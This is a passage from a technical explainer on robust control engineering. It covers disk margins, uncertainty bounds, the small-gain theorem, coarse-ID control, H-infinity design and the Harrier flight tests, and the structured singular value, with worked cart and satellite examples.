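The loop has a gain margin of 3.6 and a phase margin of 29 degrees. The size of S − ½ peaks at 2.18, at a frequency of 1.96 radians per second, so the disk margin is 1/2.18, or 0.46. This guarantees stability if the gain alone changes by up to a factor of 1.6, or the phase alone by up to 26 degrees. A joint error at the edge of the disk, with 23 per cent more gain and 23 degrees more lag, destabilises the loop.

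The same calculation for the cart with k = 5 and for the extreme loop gives the following comparison:

| Loop | Gain margin | Phase margin | Disk margin | Joint error that destabilises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, k = 5 | 3.1 | 61° | 0.88 | Gain × 2.1 with 31° of lag |
| Example above | 3.6 | 29° | 0.46 | Gain × 1.23 with 23° of lag |
| Extreme loop | 2.1 | 45° | 0.13 | Gain × 1.10 with 5° of lag |

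The second loop fails the 45-degree requirement and the third passes it, yet the second has more than three times the disk margin of the third.

Engineers can shift the disk if they expect the gain to rise by a larger factor than it falls, or the reverse. A skew parameter σ changes the formula to

α = 1 / max |S + (σ − 1)/2|

The version above has σ = 0. With σ = 1, the disk margin is the shortest distance from the curve of L to −1.

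The calculation also identifies the error that destabilises the loop. Engineers can turn this error into a dynamic component and add it to a detailed nonlinear simulation to see how the aircraft would behave.

A required value of α would still be a convention, like 6 decibels, unless engineers compared it with what they know about the plant. A single α applies the same disk at every frequency, so Seiler and colleagues also compute the margin at each frequency. An engineer can then compare each margin with the error expected at that frequency.

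## How is ignorance about a system written as a bounded set?

A disk margin allows the same error at every frequency, but engineers usually know roughly at which frequencies their model is accurate. In robust control, the engineer uses this knowledge by describing the plant as a nominal model combined with an unknown error and stating how large the error can be at each frequency. The model and the bound together define the uncertainty set, the collection of plants that the guarantee covers.

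### Parameters, neglected dynamics and disturbances

Sometimes an engineer knows the right form of an equation but not one of its numbers. If the cart's motor produces between 80 and 120 per cent of the commanded velocity, its gain is 1 + 0.2δ, where δ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Neglected dynamics are behaviour that the equation leaves out, such as the cart's delay or the bending of an aircraft's wings. A disturbance is a signal from outside, such as wind pushing on the cart.

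A disturbance such as wind can push the cart off target, but it cannot make a stable linear loop unstable, because it does not depend on what the loop does. An error in the plant can make the loop unstable, because the loop's own signals pass through it. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, point out that the most popular identification methods, which fit models to recorded inputs and outputs, attribute all uncertainty to added noise. In their view, the mismatch between these methods and robust control had hampered robust control's practical use.

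Seiler (2019) warns in *Robust Control* that even high-fidelity models miss some of the real dynamics, which he calls "unknown unknowns". Varying a model's parameters does not capture these dynamics, so robust control represents them as an error of limited size and unspecified form.

### A weight that grows with frequency

The most common description gives the error as a fraction of the nominal plant P:

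true plant = P(1 + WΔ), with ‖Δ‖ ≤ 1

Here Δ stands for any stable linear system that satisfies the bound. The H-infinity norm, ‖Δ‖, is the largest factor by which Δ can amplify a signal, measured by the square root of the signal's energy. It equals the peak gain of Δ's frequency response. The weight W is a function of frequency that the engineer chooses. Since ‖Δ‖ is at most 1, |W| at each frequency is the largest relative error allowed there. Δ can have any phase, so the possible values of 1 + WΔ at each frequency fill a disk of radius |W| around 1. As with the classical margins, the true plant must have the same number of unstable modes as the model.

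For the cart, the nominal plant is 1/s and the neglected dynamics are a delay of up to 0.1 seconds. At frequency ω, the delay turns a point on the unit circle through an angle of at most 0.1ω radians. The relative error is the straight-line distance between the point's old and new positions. This distance is never longer than the arc between them, so the error is at most 0.1ω, which is the magnitude of W = 0.1s at that frequency. W therefore allows an error of 10 per cent at 1 radian per second and 100 per cent at 10 radians per second.

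At frequencies where the possible error exceeds 100 per cent, the disk contains zero and negative numbers, so the engineer no longer knows whether the plant responds to a command at all, or in which direction. Feedback must be weak at those frequencies, because a correction could push the plant the wrong way.

### Collecting the unknowns in one block

To analyse the closed loop, engineers separate what they know from what they don't. They write each uncertain element as a nominal part plus an unknown of size at most 1, scaled by a weight. They then collect the unknowns in a single block Δ. The plant model, controller and weights form a known system M, and the closed loop becomes M and Δ connected in a ring.

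With one unknown, M is easy to find. Let d be the signal that leaves Δ and adds to the cart's command. Through the plant and controller, d changes the command by −Td, where T is the complementary sensitivity. The weight W turns this change into −WTd, which is the input to Δ, so M = −WT.

Seiler gives an example with three unknowns. The plant's state grows on its own at a rate between 0.8 and 1.1 per second, its input gain lies between 1.7 and 2.6, and its actuator has a dynamic error of size up to 0.1. Pulling these unknowns out of the model gives a Δ with two real numbers and one dynamic system on its diagonal, and zeros elsewhere. Ignoring those zeros is safe but pessimistic. *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* (Doyle, 1985) reviews the structured singular value, a sharper measure for such cases.

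### The small-gain theorem

By the small-gain theorem, a ring of two stable systems is stable if the product of their largest amplifications is less than 1. Call this product m. A signal that enters the ring returns with at most m times its original size, then m² times, and so on. The total is at most 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) times the original size, so bounded inputs produce bounded signals everywhere in the ring. This argument does not use linearity, so it also works for nonlinear and time-varying errors.

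Since Δ has size at most 1, the controller stabilises every plant in the set if

|WT| < 1 at every frequency

with the peak, ‖WT‖, also below 1. If |WT| does reach 1 at some frequency, the set contains a Δ with just the phase needed to return a wave at full size and in step with itself, and the loop oscillates indefinitely. The test is therefore exact for this set, and a guarantee can be pessimistic only because the set contains plants that cannot occur.

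For the cart, T = k/(s + k), so

|WT| = 0.1ωk / √(ω² + k²)

This rises with frequency towards 0.1k, so the test guarantees stability for every k below 10. The true limit for a delay of 0.1 seconds is 15.7.

At k = 12, for example, the set contains a plant that destabilises the loop at 18 radians per second. At that frequency, this plant amplifies the cart's response by a factor of 1.5 and delays it by 90 degrees. A pure delay never amplifies, so this plant cannot occur, but the bound of 0.1ω does not exclude it.

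Most of the gap comes from using the arc length instead of the straight-line distance. The largest error is exactly 2 sin(0.05ω), which rises to a maximum of 2 at 31 radians per second. With disks of this radius, the guaranteed limit rises from 10 to 14.8. The rest of the gap remains because a disk includes combinations of gain and phase that no delay produces. The engineer can also choose a better centre by including a delay of 0.05 seconds in the nominal model. The true delay then differs from the nominal one by at most 0.05 seconds, and even the simple arc-length bound guarantees stability up to about k = 11.5.

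The unknown need not multiply the plant. Schuster (2023), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, lists six common forms, which reduce to four for a plant with one input and one output. Each has its own small-gain test, where K is the controller and S is the sensitivity:

| True plant | An error it can describe | Test at every frequency |
|---|---|---|
| P + WΔ | A neglected resonance | \|WKS\| < 1 |
| P(1 + WΔ) | A delay or actuator lag | \|WT\| < 1 |
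| P/(1 + WΔP) | An uncertain growth rate | \|WPS\| < 1 |
| P/(1 + WΔ) | An uncertain low-frequency response | \|WS\| < 1 |

The third form can describe plants that are unstable when the model is not. Suppose the cart's track curves, so that the cart drifts away from the target at a speed of a times its distance from it, where a is unknown but lies between −a₀ and a₀. For this plant |WPS| is at most a₀/k, so the small-gain test guarantees stability whenever k exceeds a₀, which is also the true limit.

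### Where the bounds come from

Some bounds come from physics. Lehtomaki and colleagues explain that the largest variation in a flight control system comes from dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air, which changes the effect of every control surface at once. Dynamic pressure depends on speed and altitude, so the aircraft's operating limits also bound the variation.

Other bounds come from tests. Engineers can measure the frequency response of many units, or of one unit many times, and choose a nominal model near the middle. For an additive error, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems* then describe finding the largest deviation from the nominal plant at each frequency and choosing a stable W that is at least that large at every frequency. The choice of nominal model affects the size of the error. If a plant's gain lies between 0.1 and 10, a nominal gain of 1 gives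 a relative error of up to 900 per cent, while a nominal gain of 5.05 gives at most 98 per cent.

Engineers test only some units and conditions, so they must judge how much to enlarge the bound to cover the rest. A bound that is too small may exclude the real plant, and one that is too large may leave no controller that passes the test. The form of the set also matters. A norm-bounded set contains models of arbitrarily high order, and according to MIT OpenCourseWare, it greatly overestimates the set of possible plants if the main uncertainty is in a few parameters.

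### Learning the model and its error bound from data

When the plant is unknown, the same data can provide both the nominal model and the bound. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, call their version of this approach coarse-ID control. They assume a plant that moves in discrete steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

The state x has n entries, the input u has p entries, w is random noise, and the matrices A and B are unknown. The method has three steps:

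1. Run N experiments with random inputs, and estimate A and B by least squares.
2. Bound the estimation errors by ε_A and ε_B, so that the true matrices lie within these distances of the estimates with high probability.
3. Design a controller that stabilises every plant within the bounds and has a low LQR cost.

The third step uses the small-gain theorem. The design method computes g, an upper bound on the amplification around the loop that the estimation errors create. If g is less than 1, the controller stabilises every plant in the set, and its cost on the true plant is at most 1/(1 − g) times its cost on the estimated one.

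Dean and colleagues compare the resulting cost J with J\*, the lowest cost possible for someone who knew A and B exactly. They prove that

(J − J\*) / J\* ≤ 5h(ε_A + ε_B‖K\*‖)

provided the right-hand side is at most 1. Here K\* is the optimal controller, and h is the H-infinity norm from noise to state when K\* controls the true plant. Combining this with the statistical bounds gives a guarantee in terms of the number of experiments. With probability at least 1 − η, and for large enough N,

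(J − J\*) / J\* ≤ C √((n + p) log(1/η) / N)

The constant C depends on the plant, the cost and the noise. Quadrupling the number of experiments halves the bound. Unlike the guarantee for the cart, this one holds only with a given probability, because an unlucky set of experiments may produce error bounds that exclude the true plant.

The theorem assumes that the plant is exactly linear and does not change over time. It also assumes that sensors measure the full state, the noise is Gaussian, and the experimenter can restart the plant from zero for every run. The proof uses only the last step of each run to keep the samples independent.

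The proved error bounds are also loose. Take a plant with three states and three inputs, with inputs and noise of unit variance. At 95 per cent confidence, the basic formula requires at least 119 experiments, and it then bounds the error in B by about 11. In Dean and colleagues' example, B has size 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million experiments. They also derive a less conservative bound from the recorded data, but in their simulations they use the bootstrap, which generates artificial data from the estimated model 2,000 times, re-estimates the matrices each time and measures how much they vary. The bootstrap bounds were typically about twice the true errors, but the probability that they hold is only approximate.

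In *Coarse-ID Control*, Recht interprets the example as a data centre with three server racks. Each rack heats up by one per cent per step without cooling, and electricity is expensive. If the least-squares estimate wrongly shows a rack cooling on its own, a controller designed as if the estimate were exact may hardly cool it, and the rack overheats. In simulations by Dean and colleagues, this nominal design stabilised the true plant in only about 80 of 100 cases after 60 experiments, and gave no warning of failure in the others. When the error bounds are too large, the robust method reports that it can find no solution.

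The nominal design often had a lower cost when it did stabilise the plant. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) shows that once the estimates are accurate enough, the nominal design's excess cost shrinks with the square of the estimation error, whereas the coarse-ID bound shrinks only in proportion to the error. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that robust control does better when data are scarce but may be too conservative. The robust method is therefore most useful when the engineer has too little data to trust the estimate.

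### Testing the bound

The guarantees from all these methods depend on the bound being valid. In coarse-ID control, the design step tolerates nonlinear errors if they are small enough, but the statistical step that supplies the bound assumes a linear plant. If the cooling units saturate, the stated probability no longer applies. Bounds for neural network models are even harder to justify.

Experiments can test a bound, however. Smith and Doyle propose checking whether any Δ in the set, together with noise within its own limits, could have produced the recorded data. If none could, the data refute the set. A later experiment may still refute a set that passes, and no finite number of experiments can prove the bound, because the plant may behave differently at an untested frequency, at a larger amplitude or after years of wear.

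Suppose the cart's delay is 0.15 seconds, but the engineer still assumes a relative error of at most 0.1ω and can measure that error to within 0.1. At 2 radians per second, the true error is 0.30 and the bound is 0.20, so measurement noise could explain the difference and the engineer can't reject the bound. At 10 radians per second, the true error is 1.36 and the bound is 1.00, so the difference is too large to be noise and the engineer can reject the bound.

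Even then, an engineer could keep the false bound by assuming noisier measurements. But this would attribute an error in the plant to noise, and unlike noise, a plant error can destabilise the loop.

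## How does H-infinity control design for the worst disturbance?

Engineers use the small-gain theorem to test an existing controller. H-infinity control, developed in the 1980s, computes a controller that passes such a test, and it treats disturbances in much the same way as errors in the plant. It limits the largest effect that any disturbance of a given energy can have, whereas LQG minimises the average effect of random noise.

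### From average noise to the worst signal

George Zames of McGill University proposed the new objective at a conference in 1979 and developed it in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (Zames, 1981). Earlier optimal methods, including LQG, assume that the disturbance has a single known spectrum. Zames objected that in many practical problems the designer knows only that the disturbance belongs to some set. In audio equipment, for example, the disturbance is often a narrow-band signal somewhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz rather than noise spread over the whole band.

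The H-infinity norm, which bounds Δ in the small-gain test, also measures the effect of the worst disturbance. For a stable linear system G with input w and output z, it is

‖G‖∞ = max ‖z‖ / ‖w‖ = max |G(jω)|

Here ‖w‖² is the energy of w, meaning its square integrated over time, and the second maximum is over all frequencies. The system multiplies the energy at each frequency by |G(jω)|², so it cannot multiply the total energy by more than the largest of these values. A sine wave at the peak frequency comes arbitrarily close to this limit if it lasts long enough, so the two maxima are equal. If the system has several inputs and outputs, |G(jω)| becomes the largest singular value of a matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input.

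The H2 norm, which LQG minimises, is the root-mean-square output when the input is white noise, meaning noise with equal power at all frequencies:

‖G‖₂² = (1/2π) ∫ |G(jω)|² dω

The H2 norm therefore depends on the area under the curve of |G|², and the H-infinity norm on the height of its peak. The difference matters most for a structure that resonates, such as a wing with little damping. For the standard model 1/(s² + 2ζs + 1), where ζ is the damping ratio, the norms are:

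| Damping ratio ζ | H2 norm | H-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 50 |

Reducing the damping tenfold makes the response to a sine wave at the resonance ten times larger, but it makes the response to white noise only about three times larger, because little of the noise falls near the resonance.

Zames also wanted a measure suited to uncertain plants. The H-infinity norm of two systems in series is at most the product of their H-infinity norms, a property that the small-gain theorem uses and the H2 norm lacks. In *Feedback, minimax sensitivity, and optimal robustness* (1983), Zames and Francis used a weighted H-infinity norm to measure both sensitivity to disturbances and robustness to plant errors.

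According to Doyle, H-infinity methods were developed mainly for robust stability, and the worst-case treatment of disturbances came with it: "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything." Few real disturbances are concentrated at the frequency where a loop is weakest, but an error in the plant can feed the loop's own signals back at exactly that frequency.

### A game between the controller and the wind

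The cart shows how the design works. Let x be its distance from the target, u the velocity that the controller commands and w the velocity that the wind adds. Without the delay,

dx/dt = u + w

The designer wants both x and u to stay small, and asks that their combined energy never exceed γ² times the energy of the wind. This is a zero-sum game. The controller tries to minimise, and an imaginary opponent who chooses the wind tries to maximise,

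J = ∫ (x² + u² − γ²w²) dt

The opponent incurs a penalty of γ² for each unit of wind energy, so a smaller γ lowers the penalty and makes the controller's task harder. This is a differential game, meaning one in which the players act continuously, and Doyle cites a 1991 book by Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard on the connection between such games and H-infinity control.

To solve the game, add the rate of change of px² to the cost, where p is a positive number still to be chosen, and complete the squares:

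x² + u² − γ²w² + d(px²)/dt = (u + px)² − γ²(w − px/γ²)² + [1 − (1 − 1/γ²)p²] x²

The term in square brackets vanishes if

p = 1 / √(1 − 1/γ²)

Now add up both sides over time for a cart that starts and finishes at the target. The px² term contributes nothing, which leaves

J = ∫ (u + px)² dt − γ² ∫ (w − px/γ²)² dt

The controller's best choice is u = −px, which makes the first integral zero for any wind. J is then never positive, so the guarantee holds for every wind of finite energy. The opponent's best choice is w = px/γ², a wind that pushes the cart away from the target in proportion to its distance. Neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

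As γ grows without limit, the penalty on wind drives the opponent's best choice of wind to zero, and p falls to 1, the LQR gain for this cost function. For any controller u = −kx, the worst-case gain from wind to x and u together is √(1 + 1/k²), and a long, steady wind comes closest to it. Under white noise of unit intensity, the average of x² + u² is (k + 1/k)/2.

| γ | Controller gain p | Worst-case gain | Average cost |
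|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (LQR) | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| 1.05 | 3.28 | 1.05 | 1.79 |
| 1.01 | 7.12 | 1.01 | 3.63 |

The first reductions in worst-case gain raise the average cost relatively little. At γ = 1.25, the worst-case gain is 18 per cent lower than with LQR and the average cost is 13 per cent higher. Lowering γ from 1.05 to 1.01 reduces the worst-case gain by only about 3 per cent and doubles the average cost.

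No controller that acts on x reaches γ = 1. To hold its position in a steady wind, the cart must move against the wind at the same speed, so u alone has as much energy as w. Any deviation x adds to that energy. A larger k reduces the deviation but never removes it.

The same numbers also measure how much model error each design tolerates. Suppose the track curves, so that the cart drifts away from the target at speed ax, and the motor delivers 1 + δ times the commanded velocity. Together these errors act like a wind w = ax + δu. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if √(a² + δ²) is less than one divided by the worst-case gain. This limit is 0.71 for LQR and 0.86 for the design with γ = 1.25. With a = 0.5 and δ = −0.5, the cart still returns to the target under the γ = 1.25 design, but not under LQR, because the drift exactly cancels LQR's correction.

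### The two Riccati equations

Most controllers cannot measure the whole state, and most plants have more than one. The general problem has four signals. The disturbance w contains everything from outside, including sensor noise and commands, and the error z contains everything the designer wants to keep small. The controller receives the measurement y and chooses the action u:

dx/dt = Ax + B₁w + B₂u
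z = C₁x + D₁₂u
y = C₂x + D₂₁w

The task is to find a controller that stabilises the loop and keeps the H-infinity norm from w to z below γ. A general method existed by 1984, but it required several Riccati equations of increasing size and tended to give very complicated controllers. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, reduced the problem to two Riccati equations, each the size of the plant model. With the signals suitably scaled, they are

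AᵀX + XA + C₁ᵀC₁ − X(B₂B₂ᵀ − B₁B₁ᵀ/γ²)X = 0
AY + YAᵀ + B₁B₁ᵀ − Y(C₂ᵀC₂ − C₁ᵀC₁/γ²)Y = 0

Without the terms in 1/γ², these are the LQG equations for the regulator and the Kalman filter. The new terms represent the opponent. They have the opposite sign, so the equations may have no suitable solution. A controller that achieves γ exists if and only if both equations have stabilising solutions with no negative eigenvalues and

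ρ(XY) < γ²

where ρ is the spectral radius, the largest magnitude of any eigenvalue. One such controller is

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + B₁ŵ + B₂u + ZYC₂ᵀ(y − C₂x̂)
u = −B₂ᵀXx̂, ŵ = B₁ᵀXx̂/γ², Z = (I − YX/γ²)⁻¹

The H-infinity controller resembles an LQG controller, but its estimator includes ŵ, an estimate of the worst disturbance, so it predicts the state as if that disturbance were acting on the system. The designer also cannot fully separate estimation from control. In LQG, the best state estimate does not depend on which errors the designer wants to keep small, but the H-infinity filter equation contains C₁, which defines those errors. The condition on ρ(XY) links the solutions of the control and filter equations.

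Suppose the cart's position sensor is noisy and measures y = x plus noise. Both Riccati equations then have the same solution p as the game, so XY = p². Each equation has a solution for every γ above 1, but the condition XY < γ² requires γ to exceed √2. The noisy sensor therefore raises the lowest bound the controller can guarantee from 1 to about 1.41.

For larger problems there is no formula for the lowest γ, so the designer searches for it. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, describes the procedure: choose a γ, compute the controller, then lower γ if the loop is stable and raise it if not. For the noisy cart, γ = 2 passes, 1.2 fails, 1.5 passes and 1.4 fails, which already places the limit between 1.4 and 1.5. Close to the limit, the matrix that Z inverts usually becomes singular and the calculation unreliable, so designers often settle for a slightly higher γ.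 At the other extreme, as γ grows, the controller approaches the LQG one. (The same equations also arise in risk-sensitive control, which penalises the spread of the cost as well as its mean.)

### Weights and mixed sensitivity

The theorem gives the best controller for a given w and z, so most of the designer's work is choosing them. Zames had already found the unweighted norm useless for minimising sensitivity. Every real plant responds weakly at high frequencies, so the sensitivity S approaches 1 there whatever the controller does. Its peak therefore can't fall below 1, and it doesn't measure how well the system tracks at low frequencies. To correct this, the designer multiplies S by a weight that is large at the frequencies where errors matter.

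Minimising only the robustness measure ‖WT‖ fails for a different reason. Kwakernaak points out that if the plant is stable on its own, the best solution is to switch the controller off. This makes T zero and the loop as robust as possible, but it leaves the plant uncontrolled.

Mixed-sensitivity design combines the two aims by minimising the peak over frequency of

|W₁S|² + |W₂T|²

W₁ is large at low frequencies and W₂ at high frequencies. In Kwakernaak's version, the second term uses the controller's output in place of T. The optimal controller makes the weighted sum the same at every frequency. If that sum is λ², |S| cannot exceed λ/|W₁| at any frequency, so the designer can draw the desired curve for S and use its reciprocal as the weight W₁.

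Kwakernaak demonstrates the method on a plant whose input sets its acceleration. The plant's gain is uncertain, and its actuator has an unknown lag. Kwakernaak designs the loop to respond to signals up to about 1 radian per second and expects, based on this bandwidth, that it will tolerate a lag of up to 1 second. The finished loop is stable for lags up to 1.18 seconds at the nominal gain, and for any positive gain if there is no lag.

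A harder example is steering a ship whose dynamics change with speed and loading. Without control, the ship is unstable in only some conditions, so a relative error bound like the one used for the cart cannot cover them all. Kwakernaak instead allows separate errors in the numerator and denominator of the plant's equation. The resulting controller stabilizes the ship with good margins in all five of the benchmark's operating conditions.

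These designs depended on skilled choice of weights. If the weights are chosen carelessly, the controller cancels the plant's own modes and they reappear in the closed loop, so a slowly decaying vibration, for example, would still decay slowly. Kwakernaak avoids this by building the plant's modes into a weight.

Some weights have a direct physical meaning. In the workshop *40 years of robust control* (Doyle, 2014), Gary Balas describes a fighter pilot who can move the stick up to 3 inches, at up to about 2 hertz. A weight of 3 inches that falls off above 2 hertz represents these commands. Other weights reflect the designer's preferences, such as how much control effort to accept for a smaller tracking error.

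Weights also cannot remove the limits imposed by the plant itself. Zames showed that if a plant is minimum-phase and exactly known, feedback can make the weighted sensitivity arbitrarily small. For other plants, no controller can reduce it below a certain limit, and uncertainty about the plant reduces what feedback can achieve.

### Loop shaping and the Harrier

H-infinity loop shaping lets engineers specify the loop gain, as they do in classical design, and uses optimisation to make the loop robust. Keith Glover gives the steps in the 2014 workshop:

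1. Scale the inputs and outputs so that a change of one unit is about equally important in each.
2. Add a filter W to the plant so that the loop gain is high at low frequencies and low at high frequencies.
3. Compute the controller K that maximises a stability margin called b.
4. If b is below about 0.2, choose a less demanding W and repeat. Otherwise, use W and K together as the controller.

To define b, write the filtered plant as a ratio of two stable systems, N/M, and allow an error in each:

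true plant = (N + Δ_N) / (M + Δ_M)

For the cart, N = 1/(s + 1) and M = s/(s + 1), so N/M = 1/s. A small error in M can make the plant slightly unstable, so this description, like Kwakernaak's, covers changes that a relative error does not. The loop is stable for all pairs of errors whose combined H-infinity norm is below b.

For a plant with one input and one output, b guarantees a gain margin of at least (1 + b)/(1 − b) and a phase margin of at least 2 arcsin b. Glover considers values above 0.2 to 0.3 satisfactory, and 0.3 guarantees a gain margin of 1.9 and a phase margin of 35 degrees. Guaranteeing the Air Force's margins of 6 decibels and 45 degrees requires a b of at least 0.38, although a loop with a smaller b may still meet them.

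For the cart with its delay and the proportional controller, b is 0.40 at k = 5 and 0.18 at k = 10. This agrees with the classical margins, which are adequate at k = 5 and too small at k = 10. Sometimes even the best K gives a poor margin. In one of Glover's examples, a non-minimum-phase plant that oscillates without damping, the highest possible b is below 0.1. The designer then has to accept a slower response.

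From 1988 to 1993, engineers at Cambridge University applied loop shaping to a research Harrier at the Defence Research Agency in Bedford. The Harrier is a jet that takes off vertically by swivelling its engine nozzles. In *An H∞ loop-shaping design for the VAAC Harrier*, Hyde recalls a "huge gap" between the theory and a control law that could run on an aircraft. The controllers had many states, and it was unclear how to adjust them as the flight condition changed.

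The VAAC Harrier team first switched between controllers designed for different conditions. The switching points were noticeable in piloted simulation, even with techniques meant to smooth the changeover (Hyde, 2006, *Review of Multivariable Control Applied to the VAAC Harrier*). Researchers then found that a loop-shaping controller can be written as a state estimator with feedback, much like an LQG controller, which gave the team a better way to adjust it in flight. The onboard computer was also slow, so the team designed the controller directly for a low update rate.

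Hyde, Glover and Shanks (1995) report successful flight tests in *VSTOL first flight on an H∞ control law*. They conclude that H∞ design is practical for systems with several inputs and outputs, and that it could shorten design and improve robustness and performance. The flights are good evidence that it is practical, but the potential benefits are more tentative because the claims come from the designers and rest on one research aircraft.

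### Saturation and missing dynamics

The theorem assumes a linear plant, and the H-infinity guarantee for one flight condition does not cover the change to another. In *Taking H∞ control into flight*, Hyde and Glover (1993) list actuator saturation and scheduling the controller across flight conditions among the implementation issues they had to address alongside the linear design.

Saturation can remove the guarantee entirely. Suppose the cart's top speed is 1 and a wind of speed 2 blows for T seconds. The cart drifts away at a speed of at least 1, so the energy of its deviation grows at least as fast as T³/3, while the wind's energy is only 4T. Their ratio grows without limit as T increases, so no γ holds for every wind. The guarantee holds only for disturbances too small to saturate the actuators.

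A more basic problem is that the guarantee doesn't cover errors the designer leaves out. On the delay-free model of the cart, loop shaping gives an excellent margin of b = 0.71 for every k, including k = 20, which is unstable on the real cart because of its delay. In the game, γ = 1.001 gives a controller gain of 22, which is also unstable with the delay. The designer could account for the delay with a weight on T, but would first have to suspect that it exists.

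The imaginary opponent can use only the disturbances and errors that the designer included in the game. The same restriction applies when engineers train a neural network controller against a simulated adversary. H-infinity control also treats all the errors as a single block Δ, so the opponent can combine them in ways the real plant may not allow.

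## How is robustness computed when several uncertainties act at once?

Modeling several uncertainties as a single block Δ allows combinations of errors that cannot occur. Engineers exclude these combinations by using the structured singular value, μ, which measures robustness when the errors stay separate but vary at the same time. No known method computes μ exactly in a reasonable time for every large problem, so engineers compute upper and lower bounds.

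### Two loops on a spinning satellite

MathWorks' *MIMO Stability Margins for Spinning Satellite* explains an example that it credits to a 1978 conference paper by Doyle. A cylindrical satellite spins about its axis of symmetry, and a controller regulates its rates of rotation, x and y, about the two other axes. Because of the spin, each rate drives the other:

dx/dt = 10y + u₁
dy/dt = −10x + u₂

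The sensors measure x + 10y and y − 10x. The controller feeds these signals back with the opposite sign, so u₁ = −(x + 10y) and u₂ = −(y − 10x). The terms containing 10 cancel, leaving dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −y, so each rate decays smoothly without affecting the other.

An engineer who tests each of the satellite's two control loops while the other works as designed finds an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 90 degrees. But if the first actuator delivers 10 per cent less torque than commanded and the second delivers 10 per cent more, the satellite becomes unstable.

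The reason is that the cancellation depends on exact gains. With relative errors δ₁ and δ₂ in the two actuators, the equations become

dx/dt = −(1 + δ₁)x − 10δ₁y
dy/dt = −(1 + δ₂)y + 10δ₂x

If only δ₁ differs from zero, y affects x but x does not affect y. If both differ from zero, each rate affects the other, and this creates a feedback loop that the one-at-a-time tests never include. Provided that both actuators still push in the right direction, the satellite is stable if

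(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) + 100δ₁δ₂ > 0

Equal errors do not cause instability, because they make the product δ₁δ₂ positive, but errors of equal size and opposite sign do once they reach 9.95 per cent. MathWorks obtains nearly the same limit, about 10 per cent in gain or 5.7 degrees in phase, from a disk margin that lets both channels vary independently.

### How the form of the error changes the answer

The tolerance also depends on which errors the engineer considers possible. *Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026) describes a matrix whose eigenvalues are both ½ and whose largest singular value is about 250. The system tolerates an error of size up to 2 if the error multiplies every channel by the same number, but only 0.004 if the error can be any matrix.

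One matrix with these values is

M = [ ½  250 ]
  [ 0  ½ ]

The entry 250 means that the second channel strongly affects the first, and the zero means that the first does not affect the second, so the two channels do not form a loop. An arbitrary error matrix can include a small leak from the first channel to the second. A leak of 0.004 completes the loop with an amplification of 250 × 0.004 = 1, which is enough to destabilise it. If the errors only change the gain of each channel, there is no such leak, and the entry 250 does not affect stability.

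The hardware determines whether one control loop can affect another. Recht gives the example of an espresso machine with one controller for water temperature and another for pressure. An engineer can tune the controllers separately, but they affect each other, and the grind and tamping of the coffee affect both.

### The definition of mu

The calculation uses the same ring of M and Δ as the small-gain test, but keeps the zeros outside Δ's diagonal blocks. An uncertain number is a single entry, repeated along the diagonal if it appears in several places, and a neglected dynamic effect is a full block. At each frequency, M and Δ are matrices, and their ring can sustain a signal by itself when det(I − MΔ) = 0. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define

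μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with the given structure for which det(I − MΔ) = 0)

The size of Δ is its largest singular value, which equals the size of its largest block. If no Δ with that structure satisfies the equation, μ is zero. When weights scale every block to a size of at most 1, the loop is stable for the whole uncertainty set if μ stays below 1 at every frequency.

Packard and Doyle show that two familiar quantities are special cases. If Δ is one complex number times the identity matrix, μ equals the spectral radius ρ(M). If Δ can be any complex matrix, μ equals the largest singular value σ(M). Allowing more kinds of error can only make the smallest destabilising one smaller, so every other complex structure gives a value in between:

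ρ(M) ≤ μ(M) ≤ σ(M)

For the satellite, M is largest at zero frequency, where ρ and σ both equal √101, or 10.05, so μ must equal 10.05 too. Its reciprocal is the tolerance of 0.0995 found above. For the matrix with the entry 250, ρ is 0.5 and σ is 250, so the two limits barely constrain μ for the structures between them.

μ can also cover performance. Suppose the gain from a disturbance to an error signal must stay below 1 for every plant in the set. By the small-gain theorem, this is the same as requiring the loop to stay stable when an imaginary extra block, of size up to 1, feeds the error signal back as a disturbance. The engineer adds this block to Δ and computes μ as before.

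For one loop with a relative plant error, the result is

μ = |W₁S| + |W₂T|

where W₁ sets the performance requirement and W₂ bounds the plant error. Suppose both terms equal 0.6 at some frequency. The nominal plant meets the performance requirement, because 0.6 is below 1, and every plant in the set is stable at that frequency for the same reason. But μ is 1.2, so some plants in the set miss the requirement. On the worst plant, the weighted error is 0.6/(1 − 0.6), or 1.5 times the limit. Separate tests of performance and robustness can therefore mislead in the same way as separate tests of the satellite's loops.

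### An upper bound from rescaling

The largest singular value is easy to compute, and it is always an upper bound on μ. Engineers tighten it by changing the units in which they measure the signals. Let D be a diagonal matrix that multiplies the signals at each full block of Δ by one positive number. Since D treats every signal at a block alike, DΔ = ΔD, and therefore

det(I − MΔ) = det(I − DMD⁻¹Δ)

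Rescaling M to DMD⁻¹ leaves μ unchanged but changes the largest singular value. Every D gives a valid upper bound, and the best one is

μ(M) ≤ minimum over D of σ(DMD⁻¹)

In the earlier example, where the matrix has the entry 250, each of the two channels could have its own gain error. If D multiplies the first signal by d and leaves the second unchanged, the entry 250 becomes 250d and the other entries stay the same.

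| d | Largest singular value | Guaranteed tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0.004 |
| 1/100 | 2.60 | 0.39 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.51 | 1.95 |

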